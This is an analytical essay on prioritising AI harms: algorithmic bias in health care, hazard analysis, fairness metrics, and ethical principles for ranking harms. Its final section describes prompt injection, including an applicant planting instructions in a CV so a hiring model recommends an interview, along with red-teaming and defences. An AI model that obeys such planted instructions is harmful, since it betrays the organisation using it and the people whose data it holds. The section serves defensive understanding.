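The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than white patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to qualify.

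This happened because the algorithm used a patient's future medical costs as a stand-in for the need for care. Sicker people usually cost more, but Black patients cost $1,801 a year less on average than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest this is because poorer patients may find it harder to travel to a clinic or take time off work, some Black patients distrust the health system, and some doctors treat Black patients differently. The algorithm therefore treated a lack of past care as a sign of good health, which put Black patients at a disadvantage even though its inputs excluded race.

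To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The simulation used patients' actual health, which a real algorithm can't know in advance, so the researchers also trained new algorithms on the hospital's data. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when an algorithm predicted costs and 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions. The algorithm that predicted chronic conditions was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients but better at finding ill ones. Its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the algorithm that predicted costs, and 14.8% of all active chronic conditions, compared with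 10.5%.

Doctors were supposed to use their own judgement about most patients, but they corrected very little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing the sickest of those patients would have given 26.9%.

This harm could easily have received a low score in a risk assessment. An analyst could have accurately written that the algorithm didn't use race and that it predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. Patients who weren't selected had little reason to suspect that a score was responsible. Kroll and colleagues say the developers were explicitly concerned about bias but didn't realise that their choice of stand-in hid it. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* suggests that data scientists, compliance teams and clinicians each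 lacked some of the knowledge needed to notice it.

The article also cautions that its findings come from one algorithm at one medical centre. This limitation matters less because the manufacturer confirmed the result by repeating the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients across the country. At the same risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. When the researchers and the manufacturer tested a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. The fix didn't require a new kind of algorithm, so difficulty doesn't explain why the harm had gone unaddressed.

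### Starting with what people could lose

An organisation can reduce the chance of missing such a harm by listing what people could lose before it tests the model. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) propose a method for this called Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems (PHASE). They adapted it from system-theoretic process analysis, a safety engineering method that Nancy Leveson and John Thomas developed for complex systems. Engineers use that method to study how people, organisations and machines control one another, as well as whether each part works.

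For the health-care algorithm, the four steps might go like this:

1. **List the losses and hazards.** A loss is the violation of something people value, such as a seriously ill patient's access to extra care. A hazard is a condition that could lead to a loss, such as a sicker patient ranking below a healthier one. The analyst also decides which parts of the system to examine.
2. **Draw who controls what.** The manufacturer chooses what the algorithm predicts, the hospital sets the cut-offs and doctors decide about many of the patients. The diagram also shows what information each of them gets back.
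3. **Look for unsafe actions.** The analyst asks how each decision could cause a hazard if someone makes it wrongly, fails to make it, makes it too early or too late, or applies it for too long or too short a time. Predicting cost is unsafe if some patients' costs don't reflect how ill they are.
4. **Explain how those actions could happen.** Perhaps the manufacturer never learns how ill the unselected patients are, or a doctor believes that the score measures illness.

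This is much easier with hindsight, and an analyst before the study might still have accepted cost as a measure of need. But the method would at least have required someone to ask how a sick patient could miss out on care, which is a different question from whether the cost predictions were accurate.

PHASE avoids several of the problems that lower the scores of group harms. Analysts following its guide consult Shelby and colleagues' five kinds of harm, and can list a loss without putting a number on it. They can also use the diagram to trace a harm through several organisations. In one of Rismani and colleagues' examples, a medical alert model could pass an accuracy or fairness audit and still contribute to a death because a clinician trusts it too much or misunderstands the alert.

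The researchers developed PHASE by analysing three systems: a Dutch model that warns of sepsis in premature babies, a Canadian system that adjusts insulin doses for people with diabetes, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. They consulted the insulin researchers monthly for eight months. For the image generators, they interviewed eight people and held a workshop with 15. They identified 47 potentially unsafe actions across the three systems, many of them communication failures between teams. For example, one team might send its safety requirements too late for another to use them. Graduate students then tried an early version of the guide, and the researchers revised it in response.

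These studies show that people can apply the method to quite different AI systems and find problems that a test of the model alone would miss. They don't show that PHASE reduces harm. The lead author carried out the three analyses while developing the guide, so they are weak evidence of how well it would work for a busy product team.

Rismani and colleagues say PHASE "cannot compel an analyst to be exhaustive", but that an explicit list of losses makes an omission visible and open to challenge. Readers can see one such omission in their own published lists. For the sepsis model, they list loss of life or injury, time, the physician's reputation and patient privacy. For the insulin system, they list loss of life or injury, quality of life, efficiency and money. Neither list mentions the possibility that the system works less well for some groups of patients. One could argue that loss of life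 already covers this, but an analyst who doesn't list it separately may never compare the groups.

The guide also recommends listing four to six losses and no more than ten, which keeps the analysis manageable. But Shelby and colleagues divide their five kinds of harm into 20 narrower types, so even a list of ten can't give each type its own entry. The guide's worked example is COMPAS, a program that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. The example lists four losses: the company's reputation, justice, the judge's credibility, and privacy. Two of these fall on the company and the judge, while a defendant's loss of freedom has no entry of its own.

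PHASE doesn't rank harms either. Analysts finish with a list of possible failures and their causes, which they must then rank and turn into safety requirements without instructions from the guide. Rismani and colleagues recommend having several people with different backgrounds do the analysis and compare results, because one analyst's values can affect every step. That would probably help, but it would add work to a method that already takes considerable time and expertise.

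### Discrimination law and fairness testing

A developer might object that group harms don't need a higher place on its list because discrimination law and fairness testing already deal with them. This objection is most convincing for allocative harms such as unfair hiring, because there is a decision to challenge, an organisation that made it and often a law that protects the group affected.

The EU's AI Act strengthens this argument because its list of high-risk uses extends well beyond recruitment and public benefits to education, policing, migration and the courts, as Fry (2025) notes in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*. Fry still argues that classifying AI by risk reproduces existing inequalities, because deciding what counts as a risk means deciding whose interests matter most. The list is some evidence against this, since it includes many decisions in which people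 with little power have a lot to lose. Fry's criticism is stronger for harms outside those areas. For example, an image search that demeans Black women doesn't clearly belong in any of them, because it doesn't decide who gets a job or a benefit.

Even in hiring, a legal test may allow differences between groups that add up over many applicants. Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus, in a 2020 article that Stoyanovich and Wood also reprint, describe a US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission rule that any group's acceptance rate should be at least 80% of the most successful group's rate. Suppose a shared hiring tool selects 10% of majority applicants for interview and 8.5% of equally qualified minority applicants. The ratio is 85%, so every employer passes. But if a million minority applicants go through the tool, they get 15,000 fewer interviews than they would at the majority's rate. An employer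 that passes this rough check may still be discriminating, but somebody would need another reason to investigate.

Fairness testing can find harms that nobody has complained about, and the health-care study shows how effective it can be when researchers have the right data. But the result depends on which definition of fairness the tester uses. Two common definitions are:

- **Equalised odds:** among people who need care, the algorithm selects the same proportion of each group, and likewise among people who don't need it.
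- **Calibration:** among the people it selects, the same proportion of each group really needs care.

When groups differ in the share of people who need care, an imperfect algorithm generally can't satisfy both equalised odds and calibration. Suppose 50 of 100 people in group A need care and 20 of 100 in group B do. The algorithm selects 80% of those who need care and 10% of those who don't in each group, so it satisfies equalised odds. It selects 45 people in group A, of whom 40 (89%) need care, and 24 in group B, of whom 16 (67%) do. Because these percentages differ, the algorithm isn't calibrated. A developer could truthfully report either that it passes on equalised odds or that it fails on calibration.

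The choice of outcome matters just as much. The health-care algorithm was roughly calibrated for cost but badly for illness. When a company reports that its system passed a fairness test, readers learn little unless the company also says which outcome it measured.

Leaving race out of the data, another common approach, isn't a reliable solution either. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* examines an algorithm for predicting health risks where family history was underreported more for some racial groups than others. Without race, the algorithm underestimated the risk for Black participants, who made up 66.1% of the higher-risk half, compared with 74.4% when race was included. But *From Algorithm to Bedside* reports that race adjustments in tests of kidney and lung function have in many cases disadvantaged Black patients. Developers therefore have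 to check how including or omitting race affects patients' health.

Kusner and Loftus warn that tests with paired CVs can underestimate discrimination, because few things about a person are as easy to change as a name. A hiring tool might treat both names equally and still penalise applicants for the neighbourhood they live in or the school they attended.

Testing can reveal even representational harms. By comparing searches for different names, researchers measured how much more often arrest-related advertisements appeared for Black-associated names. But a company couldn't use that measurement to decide whether to deal with the advertisements before or after a privacy leak, because there is still no agreed way to weigh representational harms against privacy harms.

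## Moral principles for deciding which harm comes first

Anyone who ranks a demeaning search result above or below a privacy leak relies on a moral principle, even if they can't state it. The main principles are easiest to compare in a case with undisputed facts, such as the invented one below.

A benefits agency uses an AI screener on 100,000 applications a year. The screener makes two kinds of mistake:

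- **Harm A, the underpayments:** it miscalculates 20,000 awards, and each of these people loses €50. The total is €1.0 million.
- **Harm B, the refusals:** it wrongly refuses 300 people, who lose €3,000 each. All of them belong to a minority of 2,000 applicants. The total is €0.9 million.

Both faults cost the same to repair, and the agency's engineers have time to repair only one this year.

### Adding up the losses

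An agency that wants to minimise the total loss fixes the underpayments first, because they cost €100,000 more. Expected-harm formulas also rank harms by total loss. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, describes the value they produce as the standard meaning of "risk" in professional risk analysis.

The best argument for adding up losses is that it treats everyone alike, since a euro counts the same whoever loses it. In the 1950s the economist John Harsanyi made the idea more precise by asking what people would choose if they had an equal chance of being anyone affected. An applicant in that position would lose an average of €10 from the underpayments (a 20% chance of losing €50) and €9 from the refusals (a 0.3% chance of losing €3,000).

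But people pay more than their average loss to insure their homes, because one large loss can hurt more than many small ones. Harsanyi's argument is about wellbeing, and money is only a rough measure of that. Economists often assume that a loss hurts according to the share of income it takes:

hardship = ln(income before the loss ÷ income after it)

If every household has €12,000 a year, the underpayments cause 83.5 units of hardship and the refusals cause 86.3, so the refusals come first. At €20,000 a year, the underpayments cause 50.1 units and the refusals cause 48.8, so the underpayments come first again. Two officials who both want to minimise total hardship could therefore disagree about which to repair first if they assume different household incomes.

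Even this calculation has to measure every harm on one scale. The encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics* reports that critics object to pricing all harms in money because doing so depends on controversial value judgements. In the example, the €3,000 leaves out the experience of minority members who discover that the agency wrongly refuses only them.

The main philosophical objection is to aggregation, which means letting many small losses together outweigh a few heavy ones. John Rawls objected in 1971 that this ignores the separateness of persons. One person can sensibly accept a loss today for a larger gain tomorrow, because the same person gets both. But the 300 refused applicants get nothing from the €50 payments that the agency restores to other people, and no single person loses €1.0 million.

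### Giving heavy losses more weight

One response is to keep adding, but to give heavy losses extra weight. Squaring each loss is a simple way to do it:

- Underpayments: 20,000 × 50² = 50 million
- Refusals: 300 × 3,000² = 2.7 billion

Squaring each loss makes the refusals outweigh the underpayments 54 to 1. Squaring is a strong weighting, but raising each loss to the power of 1.03 is enough to put the refusals first.

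In the 1990s, the philosopher Derek Parfit defended a related principle, the priority view, which holds that a benefit matters more morally the worse off its recipient is. Priority depends on how badly off people are, not on how much they lose, so a millionaire who lost €3,000 would get none. This distinction matters little at a benefits agency, where nearly every applicant is poor.

The priority view explains why the worst off should come first without treating equality as valuable in itself. Someone who cared only about the gap between the minority and everyone else could close it by wrongly refusing 15% of the other applicants too. On the priority view, this would be no improvement, because it makes thousands of people worse off and helps nobody.

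The priority view's weakness is that nobody has a good way to choose the weights. A power of 1.03 makes the two harms nearly equal, while a power of 2 makes one 54 times as important as the other. The view also still allows aggregation, so with squared losses, about 1.1 million underpayments of €50 would outweigh the 300 refusals. In 2009, Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve argued that when a choice affects only one person, the view can require a helper to be more cautious than that person's own interests would justify.

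### Comparing people one at a time

T. M. Scanlon's contractualism compares individual losses rather than totals. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he argued that an act is wrong if any principle permitting it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. People may object on their own behalf, but they can't add their objections together. A refused applicant can object to losing €3,000 if the agency repairs the underpayments first, while an underpaid applicant can object only to losing €50 if it repairs the refusals first. The refusals therefore come first, and they would still come first if there were only one.

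In Scanlon's best-known case, a technician at a television station is trapped under equipment and suffering painful electric shocks during a World Cup match. Rescuing the technician would interrupt the broadcast for 15 minutes. Most people think the station should rescue the technician however many millions are watching. This is hard to explain if viewers' small annoyances can add up to outweigh one person's severe pain.

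One-by-one comparison is harder to defend when the losses are closer in size. If the screener underpaid 20,000 people by €2,900 each, it would still put the 300 refusals first, because €3,000 is more than €2,900, even though the underpayments would total €58 million. Scanlon lets numbers break a tie between equal objections, but these aren't quite equal. Other philosophers, including Frances Kamm and Voorhoeve, have looked for a middle position in which large numbers count only when the individual losses are comparably serious. This gives sensible answers for underpayments of €50 and €2,900, but somebody still has to decide where between those amounts a loss becomes comparable.

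Another difficulty is that the agency doesn't know in advance whom the screener will refuse. If each applicant objects to their average loss, the ranking depends on what the agency knows about its applicants. Averaged over everybody, the refusals cost €9 per person and the underpayments €10. But a member of the minority has a 15% chance of being wrongly refused, an average loss of €450. An agency that never compared its error rates by group would wrongly rank the underpayments first.

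It might also care less about victims it can't name. Hansson notes that societies pay much more to save known individuals, such as trapped miners, than to prevent the same number of deaths among people nobody can identify. In one of Hansson's examples, chemicals each cause about five extra cancers among 1,000 people. Doctors can identify the victims if the cancer is otherwise almost unknown, but if the chemical raises the rate of a common cancer from 10% to 10.5%, they can't distinguish the extra cases from random variation. The suffering is the same, and Hansson thinks it hard to justify treating the victims differently. The agency's 300 wrongful refusals are hard to identify for much the same reason if it also correctly refuses several hundred minority applicants a year.

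### Fair exposure to risk

In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance*, Hansson (2003) finds that methods for valuing combinations of outcomes and probabilities don't settle which risks are acceptable. Hansson starts instead from a "prima facie moral right not to be exposed to risk", meaning a right that everyone has unless something stronger overrides it. The right must often be overridden, because nobody could drive a car or run a benefits office without putting other people at some risk. Hansson argues that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage.

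Suppose the screener speeds up decisions, and each applicant values this at €30. An applicant outside the minority loses an average of €10 through underpayment, for a net gain of €20. A minority applicant also loses an average of €450 through refusals, for a net loss of €430. The system leaves 98,000 people better off and 2,000 worse off, so it fails Hansson's test until the agency fixes the refusals. If underpayments were the only harm, the system would pass, provided they fell evenly on everyone.

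This principle is useful because applying it means checking who bears a risk and who gains from it, which a total can't show. Its weakness is that "fair system" is vague. A defender of the agency could say that the minority also benefits from roads, hospitals and vaccines, so the system as a whole works to its advantage. Almost any single risk can meet the principle if the system is defined broadly enough.

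The example's numbers also help the refusals, because the two totals are so close. If each underpayment were €500, the principles would divide differently:

| Principle | What to repair first if each underpayment is €50 | What to repair first if it is €500 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest total loss in money | Underpayments | Underpayments |
| Squared losses | Refusals | Underpayments |
| Heaviest individual loss | Refusals | Refusals |
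| Fair exposure to risk | Refusals | Refusals |

Van de Poel (2025) calls this kind of doubt moral uncertainty, and gives the example of whether governments should seek the greatest good for the greatest number or take individual rights into account. An official who can't decide which principle is right can still look for a ranking that most of the principles support. Such a ranking is fairly easy to find in the original example, but not when the underpayments are €500, so the official then has to choose between the principles.

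### Treating a refusal as a wrong

All the principles so far treat the refusals as losses of some size, but on a rights-based view they are also wrongs. The 300 people were entitled to the money and to the same treatment as everyone else, and the agency denied them both. Saving €1.0 million for other people doesn't cancel that wrong, just as an employer can't justify withholding one worker's wages by giving everyone else a bonus.

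This view has the strength of giving people protection they can rely on. If a large enough saving elsewhere could justify a wrongful refusal, an applicant's entitlement would depend on what the agency might do for others with the same money, and the benefits to others would usually outweigh the claims of a minority of 2,000.

But the 20,000 underpaid people were also entitled to their €50. If no violation may be traded against another, the agency cannot decide which to repair first. Risk makes the problem worse because almost everything an agency does has some chance of violating somebody's rights. Steigleder notes in *Risk and Rights* that earlier writers often pointed out the difficulty of saying which risks are acceptable given people's rights, and that attempts had not got beyond "philosophical sketches". Any organisation that wants to use a rights-based view therefore needs a way to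 rank violations.

### Scale, scope and irremediable character

The most influential method comes from the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011). The principles create no new legal obligations, but they apply to every business, including whichever company built the screener. The agency is part of the state, so its duties come directly from human rights law.

The United Nations expects businesses to address all the harm they do to human rights. Under Principle 24 of its Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, businesses that can't do everything at once should start with the impacts "that are most severe or where delayed response would make them irremediable". According to the commentary, severity depends on "their scale, scope and irremediable character", and other work in support of human rights "does not offset a failure to respect human rights".

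A later United Nations guide to interpreting the principles says that human rights law contains no hierarchy of rights. The ranking therefore concerns how badly an impact affects people, not whether privacy matters more than social security. An impact is severe if it has any one of the three characteristics. OpenAI also uses the word "irremediable", but as one of several conditions a risk must meet to be included on its list.

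The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) adapts these ideas to AI. The Council is a human rights organisation with 46 member states. HUDERIA is its voluntary guidance for public bodies and companies on assessing how AI systems affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its examples of AI-related risks include wrongly denied benefits.

HUDERIA replaces "irremediable character" with "reversibility" and adds probability. Applied to the screener, its four factors look like this:

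| Factor | HUDERIA's wording | Underpayments | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | "the seriousness of the potential harm" | €50 each | €3,000 each, perhaps several months' rent |
| Scope | "the number of affected persons and the time frame of the impacts" | 20,000 people, with short-lived effects for most | 300 people, some of them in debt for years |
| Reversibility | "possible reparability or restoration for affected persons to their pre-impact situation" | A later payment restores nearly everyone | A later payment can't undo an eviction |
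| Probability | "the likelihood that a given adverse impact will occur" | 20% | 0.3% of all applicants, 15% of the minority |

The refusals are clearly worse in scale. Assessors using HUDERIA also consider whether some people would suffer more from the same harm, and a person with no savings who can't read the refusal letter probably would.

The underpayments are wider in scope than the refusals, even after adjusting for exposure. HUDERIA considers each group's "level of exposure", meaning the proportion of the group that a system harms, and says that poorer people may be highly exposed to a system that allocates public benefits. This adjustment raises the proportion harmed by the refusals from 0.3% to 15%, but the underpayments affect 20% of everyone. Since one characteristic is enough to make a harm severe, a business could reasonably call the underpayments severe too.

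Under Principle 24, the refusals come first because they get harder to put right with every month of delay. The United Nations guide gives the example of a worker who is unfairly dismissed and has to move away to find another job, which makes it harder for the employer to reinstate them. In the guide, financial compensation counts only as far as it can restore people to a situation equivalent to the one they were in before. A late repayment can therefore make up for almost every underpayment, but not for a refusal that caused a family to lose its home.

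The underpayments come next. The guide describes the ranking as a sequence, so a business that has dealt with its most severe impacts must move on to the next until it has addressed them all. This differs in an important way from a framework that tracks a few risks and sets no deadline for the others. In practice the difference may be smaller, because a business won't reach the lesser impacts if it never finishes dealing with the severe ones.

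Under HUDERIA, assessors can combine the factors using numbers, matrices or qualitative judgement, and they should consider grave harms to a few people as well as slight harms to many. Two careful teams could follow this method and reach different rankings, especially if the underpayments were €500.

The frameworks also differ on how much probability should count. The guide says that a low probability alone can't justify giving a severe impact lower priority, and that severity must be the dominant factor. HUDERIA has assessors weigh probability and severity together. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, does the same in its guidance on responsible AI, which makes the significance of a harm "a function of its likelihood and severity". Its example of a harm with significant scope is a biased government welfare system that cancels financial aid for thousands of families, a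 case similar to the refusals.

The disagreement matters a great deal for an event that might never happen, but hardly at all for the screener, because both harms happen every year.

HUDERIA isn't purely rights-based either. Early on, assessors consider whether a system's benefits outweigh its risks, which sounds much like adding up benefits and harms. They also consider whether the system is incompatible with respect for human rights and whether its effects will be equitable across groups, so a large total benefit isn't supposed to settle the question. The screener's effects, as it stands, will not be equitable.

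### Whether extinction risks come first

Some people think that one kind of harm should come before all the others. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Everything that matters to people, including fair treatment by a benefits agency, depends on their being alive.
2. Extinction would destroy all of it at once, and nobody would be left to repair the damage.
3. There is a real chance that advanced AI will cause extinction, and people can reduce that chance now.
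4. Reducing it should therefore come before reducing harms that humanity would survive.

With 8 billion people alive, cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million would save 8,000 lives on average. Parfit argued in 1984 that extinction would be a greater loss than the deaths of everyone alive, because a war that killed everyone would be far worse than one that killed 99% of people and left the survivors to rebuild. In 2013 the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated that the Earth alone could support at least 10^16 future lives. By that estimate, cutting the risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth 100 million lives.

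The first two steps are hard to deny, but they don't establish the fourth without the third. Everyone's interests also depend on oxygen, yet no government makes protecting the oxygen supply its first priority, because little threatens it. The case depends on how likely extinction is and how much the next euro or hour of work would reduce the risk. The surveys and forecasts described earlier don't settle this, since their "catastrophes" are far less severe than extinction.

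The argument is overwhelming for someone who adds up losses, but for someone who compares individuals, its strength depends on how much the risk of death falls. Suppose each person values a reduction in that risk at a rate of €5 million per life. Cutting the risk by one in a million is then worth €5 to each person, or €40 billion across 8 billion people. Someone who rejects aggregation would instead compare the €5 with the €450 that a minority applicant loses on average to wrongful refusals. The risk would have to fall by about 1 in 11,000 before the reduction was worth as much to one person as repairing the screener is to a minority applicant.

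The United Nations method gives the argument some support. Extinction is as bad as an impact can be in scale, scope and irremediable character, and a low probability alone can't lower its priority. A developer whose models might contribute to extinction could cite the guide to support putting that risk first. The benefits agency couldn't, because its screener has no real connection with the risk, and leaving 300 families without money wouldn't reduce it.

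**Uncertainty.** Critics reply that nobody knows the probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that probabilities are almost never known with certainty outside textbook cases such as fair dice. An estimate of the chance of extinction is much less certain than the screener's error rate. When the stakes are 10^16 lives, even a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving them is worth 10,000 lives on average, so a person who followed the arithmetic would never address the refusals. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism. Work meant to reduce a risk might instead increase it, since research into dangerous abilities might help someone misuse them.

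This is a good reply to anyone who relies on tiny probabilities and enormous numbers, but not to someone who thinks the chance is 1% or 10%, because an uncertain probability isn't the same as a small one. Hansson gives the example of someone who carefully checks a revolver and concludes that it is empty. That person can still reasonably refuse to let someone else aim it at their head and pull the trigger. Hansson also argues that decision-makers shouldn't ignore early signs of danger just because the evidence falls short of scientific proof. This kind of uncertainty supports precaution, but it doesn't show exactly where a harm should rank.

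**Present duties.** Another reply is that the agency owes something to the 300 people it refuses, and that a greater good elsewhere doesn't excuse it from that duty. A tenant who owes €500 in rent can't keep it because a charity would do more good with the money. On this view, the agency must repair the refusals if it is to use the screener at all, even when other good projects compete for its funds.

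The reply works well against the idea that a company may neglect the people its products harm because it also funds research on extinction, but less well when the company is itself increasing the risk of extinction. If people have a right not to be exposed to risk, such a company may be wronging 8 billion of them today, and its duty to stop is as immediate as the agency's. Many defenders of rights also accept that a terrible enough outcome could override them. Robert Nozick, one of the strictest, deliberately left the question open in 1974. But a developer can seldom claim that it must choose between fixing a biased model and preventing extinction, since the two jobs mostly need different specialists.

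Duties to future people are more doubtful. Bostrom's figure counts everyone who might ever live, and some philosophers deny that a person who never comes into existence has lost anything. Excluding those people greatly reduces the number of lives at stake, but it still leaves the 8 billion people alive now.

**Accumulating harms.** The last reply is that everyday harms and catastrophic risks are not separate. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes a decisive catastrophe, such as a takeover by a highly capable AI system, from an accumulative one, in which many smaller harms gradually weaken institutions until a shock that society would once have survived causes a collapse. If accumulative catastrophes are possible, reducing everyday harms also reduces the risk of catastrophe. Similarly, assessors using HUDERIA consider whether a system could do wider damage in combination with other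 systems that serve similar purposes.

There is some evidence that harms like the refusals can damage institutions. The Dutch government resigned in January 2021 over the childcare benefits scandal. But the country held an election two months later and its institutions kept working, so the case is also evidence that a stable society can absorb serious harm. Nobody has measured how much a biased screener adds to the chance of collapse, and any one system probably adds very little.

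The reply also gives the refused families a weak claim to attention. If a harm matters because it might bring down institutions, a harm to 300 people from a small minority with few votes and little influence will rank near the bottom.

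## Risks that remain or cannot be fixed

However an organisation ranks harms, some risk will remain after it has dealt with the highest-ranked ones. It can avoid, reduce, transfer or accept a risk. When a risk can't be eliminated, the organisation can usually still reduce it, but somebody has to decide how much of it is tolerable and who will bear it.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone puts instructions into text that an AI system is only supposed to read, and the system follows them. Suppose the small firm builds its hiring tool on a large language model and tells the model to score each CV. An applicant could add a sentence to their CV telling the model to recommend an interview, and the model might follow it. The applicant doesn't need to break into the firm's computers, because the firm itself gives the CV to the model.

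*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, compares prompt injection with an older attack in which a database runs commands that a stranger typed into a web form. Programmers can prevent the older attack because a database can keep commands separate from data. A language model has no such separation. If a firm uses one to screen job applicants, the model receives the firm's instructions and an applicant's CV as one stretch of text and predicts what comes next. Developers can label the CV as data or train the model to give priority to the firm's instructions, but the model can still mistake text in the CV for instructions. David C, the NCSC technical director who wrote the paper, thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully prevent these attacks.

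Developers say much the same. In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), OpenAI says that prompt injection, like online scams, is unlikely to ever be fully solved. Atlas is a browser with an AI agent that can click and type on a user's behalf. The admission is fairly credible because it went against OpenAI's interest in selling the product.

Both statements are predictions, and someone may still design a model that reliably separates instructions from data. Until then, anyone who lets a language model read text from strangers has to treat prompt injection as a risk that cannot be fixed.

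### What NIST's proof establishes

In June 2026 NIST announced a mathematical proof that seems to make this prediction a certainty. Apostol Vassilev, who wrote the proof, says in the announcement that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every prompt an attacker might write. Guardrails are the filters, rules and training meant to stop a model from doing what its developer has forbidden.

Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, adapts a famous result by the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true statement. The argument follows a later version by Gregory Chaitin:

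1. Treat the guardrails as a checker, which accepts a statement only if it can verify a proof of it.
2. Take a forbidden prompt and the statement "every program that outputs this prompt is longer than *n* bits". There are infinitely many forbidden prompts but only a finite number of programs with *n* bits or fewer, so the statement is true of infinitely many prompts.
3. Suppose the checker could verify the statement for one of them. Somebody could then write a program that searches through all the prompts and proofs until it finds a verified one, and outputs that prompt.
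4. This program can be short. It has to contain the number *n*, but writing down a million takes only about 20 bits, and the rest of the program stays the same length however large *n* is.
5. For a large enough *n*, the program is therefore shorter than *n* bits and outputs a prompt that supposedly no such program can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never verify the statement, even where it is true.

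Every checker therefore has a statement it can't verify about how short a program could produce a given prompt. But a guardrail doesn't need to know that to block the prompt. For example, a guardrail that refused every prompt would be useless, but no prompt could get past it. To conclude that some prompts will evade any useful set of guardrails, Vassilev also needs the argument that people can phrase a harmful request in endlessly many ways while the rules are finite. That argument is persuasive, and experience supports it, but it doesn't follow from the theorem alone.

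The theorem is weaker still for real systems, which limit the length of a prompt. The number of possible prompts is then finite, so a complete list of the forbidden ones could exist in principle. Vassilev correctly replies that nobody has the resources to test them all. A model that has a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments and accepts a million of them at a time has about 10^5,000,000 possible prompts of full length. But this is a practical limit, and defenders with better methods might not need to test every prompt.

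The proof also deals mainly with jailbreaking, in which users try to get forbidden material out of a model, rather than with instructions that a third party has planted in a document. It doesn't give the probability that an attack will succeed, which could be one in ten or one in ten billion, so an organisation can't use it to decide where to rank prompt injection among its risks.

In its announcement, NIST advises organisations to keep searching for new attacks, update their guardrails when they find one, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. This advice is sound even without the theorem, and it does not imply that organisations must accept the present level of risk.

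### Reducing the damage as well as the chance

An organisation can limit the damage from a successful attack even if it can't stop every one. Suppose a large employer's AI hiring assistant reads 200,000 CVs a year, and 200 of them contain planted instructions. A filter catches 95% of these, so 10 get through. If the assistant can only score CVs, the employer wastes up to 10 interviews. But if it can also open personnel files and send emails, any of the 10 might make it leak the records of the whole staff. A filter that catches 99% would still let two through, while removing the assistant's access to the files would prevent this leak.

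David C recommends that developers assume the model is "inherently confusable" and use ordinary software to restrict what it can do. When a model reads text from an outsider, it should have no more access than the outsider would. David C also recommends that organisations keep detailed logs, because attackers usually need several attempts and the failed ones may give them away, and warns buyers to beware of any product that claims to stop prompt injection altogether.

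Attackers also adapt to filters, so a filter that caught 95% of last year's attacks may catch far fewer of this year's. To try to stay ahead, OpenAI trained an AI attacker to find ways of misleading its browser agent. The attacker tests each idea in a simulation, reads the agent's reasoning and improves the attack. OpenAI then trains the agent to resist these attacks. The company says the attacker has discovered strategies that neither its human testers nor outside reports had identified.

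OpenAI's attacker has an advantage over criminals because it can read the agent's private reasoning. But OpenAI can fix only the weaknesses that its attacker or someone else finds. According to NIST, Vassilev's goal is to make new attacks cost more than attackers can afford. This should discourage a fraudster who wants to make money, but it may do little to stop a government that wants one particular set of files.

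### Transferring the risk to somebody else

OpenAI also advises users to keep the agent logged out of websites when it doesn't need access, to check carefully before confirming a purchase or an email, and to give narrow instructions. This advice is sensible, but it shifts part of the work to people who know much less about the danger than OpenAI does. A user who has to confirm thirty actions a day may soon stop reading them, as the benefits clerks stopped reading the files.

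Moving a risk to another party makes sense when that party is better able to reduce it. An employer that uses an AI hiring assistant, for example, knows which of its records are sensitive and can keep the assistant from accessing them, which the model's developer can't do. A contract that makes the employer responsible for restricting access may well prevent harm. If the contract only settles who pays after a leak, the staff whose records are at stake are no safer.

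Attacks on AI models are also harder to insure against than house fires. An insurer can cover fires because few of its customers have one in the same week. If thousands of employers use the same model, one new attack could work against all of them, and the insurer would face thousands of claims at once.

The people at risk may also have no contract with anybody. When a user lets an agent read an inbox, the agent reads messages from friends, patients or clients who never chose to use it and don't receive OpenAI's advice.

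### Avoiding the risk

An organisation can escape an irreducible risk only by giving up the activity that causes it. David C suggests that a system whose security can't tolerate the remaining risk "may not be a good use case" for language models. An organisation can also give up just part of the activity. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026) says that AI agents can automate tasks that are repetitive, well defined and low-risk. An employer could, for example, let an agent arrange interviews but not choose the candidates.

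NIST advises organisations to stop work on a system until its unacceptable risks are manageable. This is good advice if a fix is on its way. If no full fix exists, the organisation must either stop for good or decide that a partial reduction in the risk is enough. Waiting costs money, so it will be under pressure to accept more risk than it originally intended. It would do better to write down the conditions for restarting before it stops.

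Anthropic made a decision of this kind in November 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. The pause shows that a leading developer can treat withholding a model as a real option. But no filter is likely to stop all misuse, so Anthropic will have to decide how much protection is enough.

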